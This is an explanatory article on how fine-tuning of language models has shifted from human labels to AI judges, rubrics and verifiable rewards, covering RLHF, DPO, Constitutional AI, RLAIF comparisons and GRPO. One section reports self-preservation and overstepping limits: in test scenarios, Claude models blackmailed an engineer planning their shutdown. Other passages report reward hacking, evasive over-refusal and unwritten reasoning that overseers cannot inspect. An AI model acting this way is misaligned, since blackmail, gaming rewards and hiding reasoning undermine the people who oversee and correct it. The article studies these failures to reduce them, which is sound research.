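# Replacing human feedback in fine-tuning large language models: what is gained and what is lost

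## Where human judgement enters fine-tuning

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning is the further training that makes it an assistant, and it requires some source of judgement about which outputs are good. In the early 2020s, this judgement came mostly from people, whom developers paid to write example answers and to compare answers that the model had written. The best-known method that uses human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now get much of the judgement from other language models, automatic tests and written scoring criteria, which is cheaper and faster but can also change what the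 model learns.

### One prompt through the pipeline

A lot of later work starts from the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* covers an earlier OpenAI project that followed the same steps to summarise Reddit posts. In one of the posts it includes, a 28-year-old man in San Jose who likes doing flips off bridges and on his snowboard wants to take up gymnastics and wonders whether he is too old to start. The model has to summarise his post in a sentence or two.

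A pretrained model would carry on writing, perhaps with more of the man's life story or with replies from other users. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. People supply demonstrations, which are answers worth imitating, and the developers train the model to predict them. In the Reddit project, the demonstrations were the short summaries that users had written of their own posts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. The model can now summarise, though imperfectly. From here on it is called the *policy*, the usual term in reinforcement learning for the model being trained.

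Next, a person compares two summaries of the same post and picks the better one. OpenAI prints two such summaries beneath the gymnastics post. In summary A, the writer wants to do gymnastics but is 28, and asks (with a misspelling) if it is too late. Summary B is smoother, but in it he asks whether it is too late given that he lives in San Jose. A careful reader picks A because B has lost the reason for the worry, but a hurried reader might well pick B. Either choice becomes a *label*, a recorded judgement on an output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the research paper on the project, reports more than 64,000 such comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs.

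The developers then train a second model on these labels. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers to the choices people make:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If summary A scores 1.5 and summary B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under the formula.

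Reinforcement learning is the last step. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, all without anyone reading the summaries.

### What the training maximises

Reward alone would be a dangerous target, since the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it saw in its own training. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

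maximise β × (average reward of the policy's answers) − KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and it is zero when the two agree. The factor β sets the optimisation pressure, so a larger β pushes the policy harder towards high reward. Ouyang and colleagues, like most of the literature, multiply the penalty by β instead, so their β is one divided by the β used here, and a larger value means a gentler push. InstructGPT's objective also rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

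Without the extra term, this objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write summary A and summary B. At β = 1, the best policy produces A rather than B 73% of the time, which matches the share of people the reward model predicts would prefer A. At β = 5, it produces A more than 99% of the time.

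OpenAI trained summarisation policies with different amounts of optimisation and asked labellers to evaluate the results. The summaries improved up to a point, after which more optimisation made them worse. One over-optimised summary of the gymnastics post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

The reward model is, in OpenAI's words, "only a proxy" for human preferences, but it makes most of the judgements. In the Reddit project, people compared summaries about 64,000 times, while the reward model scored a million summaries during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. This is fairly accurate for the task, since the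 labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Automation is a matter of degree, because ordinary RLHF already puts a learned model between the person and the policy, and a developer who also gives the labelling to a language model adds a second.

Some methods don't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the exact solution above so that it gives the rewards in terms of the best policy. An answer's reward equals (1/β) × log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards. The probability that people prefer A then depends only on the policy and the starting model, and developers can fit this formula directly to the labels. Each labelled pair raises the probability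 of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with the largest changes where the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning because the policy need not generate new answers during training. It depends on the labels just as much, and it works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote them.

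### Five human contributions

People shaped InstructGPT at five points. They chose the prompts, wrote the demonstrations, labelled the answers, wrote the rules for labelling and checked the finished model. Developers have since automated all five to some extent, though very unevenly. The companies behind the leading closed models have not released full details of their training, so much of the evidence comes from developers of open models, such as DeepSeek in China.

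**Choosing prompts**, which determine what the model practises, is partly automated. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions, with at most 200 from any one user. Its labellers wrote the first batch because customers were not yet sending many instructions. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated through November 2026), language models now produce new prompts from a few seed examples and rewrite old ones. But Lambert also names prompts as one of the main things developers still pay people for, along with tasks at the limit of what models can do.

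**Writing demonstrations** is the step where replacing people has gone furthest. Lambert judges that machine-written answers have "largely won" here because strong models write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For its 2025 reasoning model, R1, DeepSeek had a partly trained version write answers, filtered them, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 of them. InstructGPT's demonstrations, by comparison, covered 13,000 prompts. In its documentation for the later V4 model, DeepSeek (2026) says only that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically" and that a small portion may be based on user input, without giving proportions.

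**Labelling** is commonly automated, but laboratories differ in how far they go. Where a task has a checkable answer, a program can score the model's answer by running test cases or comparing it with a known one. This score is a *verifiable reward*. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, describes how DeepSeek departed from the InstructGPT recipe by dropping the separate reward model. The policy evaluates the answers instead, guided by *rubrics*, which are written lists of weighted criteria, and DeepSeek trains it on judging and answering together. A language model in this role is a *judge*, and the labels or scores it writes are *AI feedback*. DeepSeek describes its own method as still using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but other laboratories have kept more people involved in labelling. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat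 human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that NVIDIA has trained several models on a mixture of human and machine feedback.

**Writing the rules** is still largely done by people for general principles, but is increasingly automated for detailed criteria. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that InstructGPT's labellers followed written instructions, supplemented by researchers' feedback on particular examples and informal conversations. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, labellers were to prioritise helpfulness while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Today developers often give such rules to an AI judge instead of a person, as rubrics or, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as a *constitution*, a written set of principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning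 for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that the documentation is often partial. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over a long dialogue.

Models can also write the rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that generates and refines them automatically. In one experiment, its rubrics supplied the reward for training a small open model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions, and the paper reports that they worked as a training signal. The test on 500 further prompts used rubrics written by experts, so people still set the standard for judging whether the automatic rubrics worked.

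**Checking the finished model** divides in much the same way. OpenAI mainly tested InstructGPT by showing labellers its answers beside those of other models, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, 85% of the time. Model judges now do much of this scoring because they are cheap, but Lambert points out that people still have to create the benchmarks and their correct answers. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* reports a programming evaluation of 114 contest problems, in which every submission runs automatically against tests that domain experts built.

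### Scalability and oversight quality

The case for automation is *scalability*, which covers cost, speed and coverage. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a strong model costs under a cent. At those prices, the 64,000 comparisons of the Reddit project would cost at least $64,000 from people and less than $640 from a model. Human labels are also slow. A typical contract might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. Developers have to book labellers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and they often discard much of the early material because of its poor quality. Coverage is the number and kinds of outputs that receive feedback. People cannot read a million summaries in the middle of a training run. OpenAI noted that when an answer takes a lot of research to verify, collecting enough human evaluations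 to train a model would take a long time.

The other side of the trade-off is *oversight quality*, which is how reliably the feedback catches what the people responsible for the model would reject. A label that favours the San Jose summary lowers oversight quality, whether a tired contractor or a judge wrote it. Random errors are *label noise*, and they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. Errors that lean the same way every time are *label bias*, and collecting more labels does not remove them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also treats systematic error as the central problem with judges.

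It is only a rule of thumb, though, and human labels can be badly biased too. The labellers in the Reddit project tended to prefer longer summaries, so the policies drifted to the greatest length allowed. With length held constant, people preferred the larger model's summary to the original poster's in 65% of comparisons, down from 70%. In OpenAI's previous project, labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought average, and this affected the trained models' summaries. OpenAI responded by hiring about 80 contractors through vendor sites instead of crowdsourcing, paying them by the hour and monitoring how often they agreed with the researchers.

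That remedy assumes that the researchers' own judgement is the right standard, which is easier to defend for summaries than for contested questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general. Oversight quality is also harder to measure than scalability. A developer can easily see what feedback costs and how long it takes, but to find out how often a judge misses outputs that people would reject, the developer needs those people to examine outputs themselves, which is as expensive and slow as human labelling.

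## How a model takes the labeller's place, and how the results compare

A reward model trains in the same way whether people or a model wrote its labels, so a developer can replace the human labeller and leave the rest of the pipeline alone. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, were the first to do this in detail. They worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests without anyone having to label its outputs as harmful.

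Bai and colleagues also wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's previous assistant, which had learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after a user asked something objectionable, it could give evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the labels, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

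### Constitutional AI, step by step

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful, with no training to be harmless. The researchers gave it prompts from *red teaming*, in which people try to get a model to produce something harmful. In their published example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (an invented name).

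The researchers then add a fixed instruction to critique the answer by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers add another instruction to revise the answer without the harmful content, and the model produces a version that strongly advises against the hacking and mentions the legal trouble it could bring. They drop the critique and attach the revised answer to the original question, so the result looks like an ordinary exchange between a user and a well-behaved assistant.

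The researchers can repeat the same steps on this exchange because it has the same form as the one they started with. They made four revisions for each prompt, each time drawing a principle at random from a set of 16. Each principle at this stage is a critique instruction with a matching revision instruction. Many of the 16 are near-duplicates about harm in general, while others target particular kinds of harm. The model sometimes wrote a revision where it should have written a critique, so the researchers also showed it a few worked examples.

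The critiques were often wrong. In another conversation, the user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks. The fourth critique objects that discussing illegal activity so frankly may be too intense for young children, although the conversation never mentions children. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, and most of the improvement came with the first revision. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a revision. The critique therefore may not explain why an answer improved, but Bai and colleagues kept it because they hoped it would make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

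The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep it useful. This mainly prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can reward a thoughtful refusal only if the model sometimes writes one.

In the second stage, the model moves from rewriting answers to taking over the labelling. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. A judge, which in the basic version is a plain pretrained model, receives the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle from a second set of 16. One of these principles is to pick the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers read off the probabilities the judge gives to (A) and (B) as the next piece of text, and rescale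 them to add up to one. For the wifi question, the judge might give 0.9 to an answer that explains why hacking is wrong and 0.1 to one that names an app.

The reward model then trains on the 0.9 itself, a *soft label*, whereas a human labeller would usually have recorded only a win for (A). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 between the two rewards, and a target of 0.6 to a difference of about 0.4. Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices the judge made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

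They also tried having the judge reason in writing before it chose, a technique called *chain of thought*. This made larger judges more accurate, but the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities jumped to nearly 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers therefore forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%, so a 99% preference had the same effect as a 60% one. This keeps the direction of the judge's preference, which was evidently the useful part, but discards almost all information about its strength.

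The last steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) learns from both AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

### What people still supplied

Bai and colleagues write that a list of principles provides the only human oversight. This is fair for the harmlessness labels, but people contributed a great deal elsewhere.

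| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | none |
| Red-team prompts for the revisions | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Labels for helpfulness | 135,296 | none |
| Labels for harmlessness | none | 182,831 |
| All prompts for reinforcement learning | 177,792 | 1,105,777 |
| Comparisons in the final evaluation | 18,409 | none |

The starting model also counts as human input, since it had been trained on human labels to follow instructions, and without that ability it could hardly have critiqued or revised anything. People also wrote the worked examples for the critiques and for the judge. The judge supplied 57% of the labels used to train the reward model. Models wrote 86% of the prompts for reinforcement learning, though by continuing from examples.

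Much depended on a short list of principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. They thought a wider group of people should eventually redo the selection. But a short list is easy to change, as they found when they trained some policies for too long. These policies became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance to their answers to most red-team prompts. One of them, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve. With human labellers, the same correction would have required new instructions and another round of labelling, which would have taken more time and money.

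For the final evaluation, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message, and picked the better answer. They rated the constitutional policies as more harmless than the policy trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional policies were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. However, Anthropic had changed its instructions since collecting the human harmlessness labels. It now told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, and Bai and colleagues say this change probably lowered the scores of the policy trained on the earlier labels. Their result is good evidence that AI labels made under a better rule can beat human labels made under a worse one, but it doesn't show how well human labels would have worked under the better rule.

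### Human and AI labels head to head

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They took existing datasets of answer pairs with human labels, had a judge label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, with data from the OpenAI project described earlier, and giving helpful or harmless replies in dialogue, with data from Anthropic. The judge was the large version of PaLM 2, and the policies and reward models were the smallest version.

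The gymnastics post can show how the labelling worked. The judge's prompt first defines a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the instructions for a human labeller. It then gives the post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and asks the judge to explain which is better. The researchers add the judge's explanation to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=", and record the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They rescale the two probabilities to form a soft label.

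The order of the summaries can affect the judge's choice, so the judge labels every pair twice, with the summaries swapped the second time. The researchers then average the two results. If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the final label for A is 0.7.

On summaries, the judge's choices matched the human labels 78% of the time. People labelling this dataset agree with one another an estimated 73–77% of the time, so the judge looks about as reliable as another person. This comparison probably overstates its reliability, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. Agreement fell to 73.8% with a smaller judge and 62.7% with the smallest. The prompt also affected agreement, sometimes unexpectedly. When the judge gave no written reasoning, adding eight worked examples to the detailed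 prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

For the final comparison, three people assessed each set of answers. They ranked the summaries and the replies in the helpfulness task from best to worst, and marked each reply in the harmlessness task as harmless or harmful. The baseline is the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning.

| Result according to human raters | AI feedback | Human feedback |
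|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first and third rows are not statistically significant, but the advantage in harmless dialogue is. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained with AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is effectively a tie.

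The AI labels were also more than ten times cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The first figure covers two calls to a model at OpenAI's GPT-4 prices at the time, each with about 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of reasoning. The second uses Google's rate for human annotation, about 11 cents for every 50 words read. Neither includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the system. Lambert's 2026 prices imply that the ratio has since grown to over a hundred.

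In the one experiment that tested a mixture of human and AI labels, on summaries, the mixture did no better than human labels alone. A policy trained on both kinds beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. A mixture should do better than either kind alone if each catches errors that the other misses. Lee and colleagues suggest other designs that might do better, such as using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers.

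### Scoring answers directly

The usual procedure trains a reward model on the judge's labels. The reward model learns from answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, so its scores become less reliable as training changes the policy's answers. A developer can fix this by labelling new answers and retraining the reward model from time to time, but that is slow.

Lee and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the reward model, in a method they call direct-RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the judge receives each new answer with a request to rate it from 1 to 10. The researchers don't simply take the rating it is most likely to give. They record the probability of every possible rating, rescale these to add up to one, and compute the expected score:

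s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a 20% probability to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is the weighted average, 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. This average can differ between two answers that would both most likely get a 7. The researchers then rescale the score to run from −1 to 1 and use the result as the reward. If the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes about 0.36.

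They tested the method with the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge to save computing power, because the judge now has to run on every answer the policy writes. Raters preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the directly scored one 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

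For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the policy before training. The trained policy still beat the original 66% of the time, an early case of what later work calls self-rewarding. Apparently a model can recognise a better answer more reliably than it can produce one, at least in this kind of dialogue.

### How much the tie proves

Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on the judge's labels. For summaries, the accuracies were 79.3% and 74.2%. The gap was larger for helpful dialogue (76.0% to 67.8%) and smaller for harmless dialogue (72.1% to 69.7%). Some advantage for human labels is expected, since the test labels come from the same source, but this raises the question of why the advantage disappears in the trained policies.

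The extra accuracy may have concerned fine distinctions that had little effect on the final answers, or the evaluation may have been too coarse to detect the difference. Both policies were small, and the Reddit summaries ran to no more than 128 tokens. A rater can read a post and several summaries in a few minutes and spot most of the summaries' faults, and so can a judge. These conditions favour replacing people, because the labels from both are reasonably good. The result doesn't carry over to a legal analysis or a long computer program, where an ordinary rater may miss the same errors as the judge. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

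The two policies may have tied partly because both were trained on labels that favoured longer answers. Their summaries averaged just over 160 characters, while the baseline's averaged 132. Adjusting for length reduces the AI-feedback policy's lead over the baseline from 21 points above an even split to 9, and the human-feedback policy's lead shrinks almost as much. On another dataset, of preferences from Reddit discussions, neither kind of feedback brought a meaningful improvement after the adjustment for length.

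Policies with equal win rates can also make different kinds of mistakes. The researchers read the summaries and found that the policy trained with human feedback sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a writer who hadn't given one, while the policy trained with AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind ranking of 70 examples showed no significant difference, but 70 is too few to say much about uncommon errors. The AI-feedback policy also made factual mistakes. One post describes a 5,000 kr computer and a monitor that cost about 2,000 kr, and the policy's summary mentions a 7,000 kr computer.

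Raters in the harmlessness trial judged only whether a reply was harmless, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. Bai and colleagues had set out to correct this kind of evasion. The 88% rate shows that AI labels made the policy safer than human labels did on these prompts, but a policy can reach such a rate by becoming less useful, and the trial did not measure usefulness.

A language model also helped choose which policy to evaluate on the human-feedback side of the trial. Reinforcement learning produces many versions of a policy. For both kinds of feedback, the researchers shortlisted four that scored well under the reward model, had a language model compare their answers with the baseline's, and read a dozen examples themselves.

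### Better labels, or better answers to copy

The Google trials did not test whether a strong model is better used to label answers or to write them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Sharma, Keh and colleagues, examined this question in 2024. At the time, developers of open models were fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a popular collection of prompts, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then applying AI feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The second step brought large improvements, but it was also the first step to involve GPT-4.

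Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects by letting GPT-4 write the demonstrations. They trained several open models in two ways on the same set of prompts. In the first, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's labels on the other 90%, using DPO. In the second, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. AI feedback beat imitation of GPT-3.5 by more than ten percentage points for nearly every model, but imitation of GPT-4 did as well or better. Once GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, adding its labels brought little or no further gain. An early Claude model in GPT-4's place gave similar results.

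They explain this with a simplified problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. A strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Labels that compare only the student's own answers can push it towards the best of them, but even that answer may be well below the teacher's average.

The formula for the best policy supports the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues divide the reward by β, whereas the version given earlier multiplies by it, so their β is the inverse of the one used here. Suppose an excellent answer has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward 3 points above that of the typical answer. At β = 1, training makes it about 20 times more likely relative to the typical answer, which raises its probability to only about 1 in 500. A larger β (smaller in their notation) would raise it further, but would also magnify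 the effect of errors in the learned reward. Imitation avoids the problem because the teacher supplies the excellent answer directly.

The model that had written the labels also judged the results, without human raters, on 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. This should have favoured the policies trained on its labels, which makes their failure to win more striking, but the evaluation doesn't show what human raters would have thought. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it much easier to compare answers than to write good ones, so human labels can be worth more than human demonstrations. For a language model, comparing two long answers may cost more than writing one.

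The main Google trials had a similar mismatch, with a large judge labelling for the smallest policy, and they did not include a policy that imitated the judge's own summaries. That simpler method could have produced some of the benefit credited to AI feedback. The trial in which the judge was a copy of the policy is harder to explain this way, because there was no stronger model to learn from and raters still preferred the result.

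Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, instead used a judge much weaker than the policy. Their judge had 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the policies had between 1.3 and 13 billion. They trained the judge with DPO on the human labels for half of Anthropic's dialogue dataset, about 50,000 pairs. The judge then labelled the other half, using the DPO formula that turns a model's probabilities into rewards. A separate reward model scored the smallest policy's answers at 4.84 on average after training on the weak judge's labels, 4.63 after training on human labels for the same pairs, and 4.52 after training on GPT-4's labels.

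The weak judge agreed with the human labellers on only 60.6% of the pairs. When they disagreed, the scoring model agreed with the judge 44.3% of the time, and so with the human labellers somewhat more often. The result is therefore weaker evidence against human labellers than it appears. Tao and Li conclude from the disagreement that the human labels must be unreliable too, and some certainly are. When a user asked which vegetables have the most health benefits, the human label favoured a reply that only asked whether the user meant nutrients over one that recommended kale and broccoli.

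Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They trained a policy only on pairs where the judge had contradicted the human label, and it still scored 4.01, which is about two thirds of the full improvement over the untrained model. Their procedure starts by having the policy imitate the preferred answers, and in most pairs even the worse answer is a passable reply. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to write like an assistant, whichever answer the label favoured. Because a policy can score this well on labels that contradict people's, the test is not a sensitive way to compare labellers. The evaluation also relied entirely on models (the reward models and GPT-4). The judge itself had learned its task from human labels, which makes it closer to an ordinary reward model than to a replacement for people.

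### From labels to training material

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates of what current judges can do. Whether to use a strong model to label training data or to write it is still an open question. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has come to rely heavily on model-written data.

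The researchers were working on a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the model acted as an autonomous agent with tools such as email, it sometimes did something seriously wrong to protect itself or reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training at the time consisted of chat conversations without tools. The researchers think that outside this setting the model relied on what it had learned from its pretraining data, which includes plenty of science fiction about misbehaving AI.

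The researchers first tried training on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and a judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning a Claude model on these transcripts reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to only 15% across three kinds of test scenario. Filtering with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, and the researchers believe that the reward model was not well calibrated for such situations.

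Every transcript the judge kept showed good behaviour, but the transcripts often included no reason for it. The researchers then generated new transcripts with added instructions telling Claude, for example, to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The new transcripts contained more reasoning about ethics, and the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

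A different dataset did equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Its users face ethical dilemmas and ask for advice, so the assistant never faces the dilemma itself. Claude drafted and improved the users' questions, working from sections of Anthropic's constitution. It then answered each question, reviewed the whole exchange against the relevant section, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. The final rewrite accounts for nearly all of the benefit, since the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% without it. This step closely resembles the revision step that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022.

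Longer documents also helped. In separate experiments, training models on model-written texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

People decided what the constitution contained, which failures to work on and which tests to trust, while models wrote nearly all the text. The quality of oversight therefore depends heavily on those tests, which Kutasov and colleagues show can mislead. Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour it measured, but not the rate in broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The advice dataset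 did better on an older version of the audit, but the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their evaluations don't cover.

Anthropic has also begun to automate the design of such training. It tested AI agents on ten kinds of alignment failure and calls the results early positive signals. It cautions that its evaluations only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

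Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a more sober assessment that December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice and stories, which Kutasov and colleagues found after many attempts and describe as surprising, but it suggests that such results are not yet typical. Lindsey is also concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Human labellers and AI judges both work from what a model writes, so neither can assess this unwritten reasoning. His team is therefore working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

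## Feedback from automatic tests and scoring rubrics

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so they need neither a labeller nor a judge. A confident tone or neat layout does not affect the reward from this check, called a verifiable reward.

DeepSeek's R1 is the standard example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, using problems with checkable answers. The company skipped training on demonstrations because it suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model could discover. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

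### One training step

DeepSeek had the policy write 16 answers to each question, but eight are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two of the eight reach the known result. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for putting the reasoning and the result between the right tags, which this example ignores.)

The average reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is 0.433. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

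advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A passing answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and a failing one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a mistaken step in a passing solution becomes more likely along with the useful steps.

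Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm used in much of RLHF, trains an extra model to predict the expected reward. That model is usually about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves the memory and computation it requires by using the group's average reward instead.

The formula also makes some questions more useful than others. If only one answer in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, but if four pass, each of them gets an advantage of 1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the case where every attempt fails as a critical challenge for hard problems. One variant of GRPO discards questions whose answers all pass or all fail, and another doesn't divide by the standard deviation because doing so biases training.

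DeepSeek gave the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, a weight of only 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move very far from its starting point, which would be risky with a learned reward model. DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the policy scores well without doing the task properly. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline.

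### Where the human judgement went

During R1-Zero's training, programs scored more than five million answers (512 at each of 10,400 steps) without a person judging any of them. People supplied the questions and the means of checking the answers. DeepSeek's training data for reasoning included about 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, each with a reference answer. DeepSeek chose what the model would practise according to what a program could check, so it left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness was difficult to determine.

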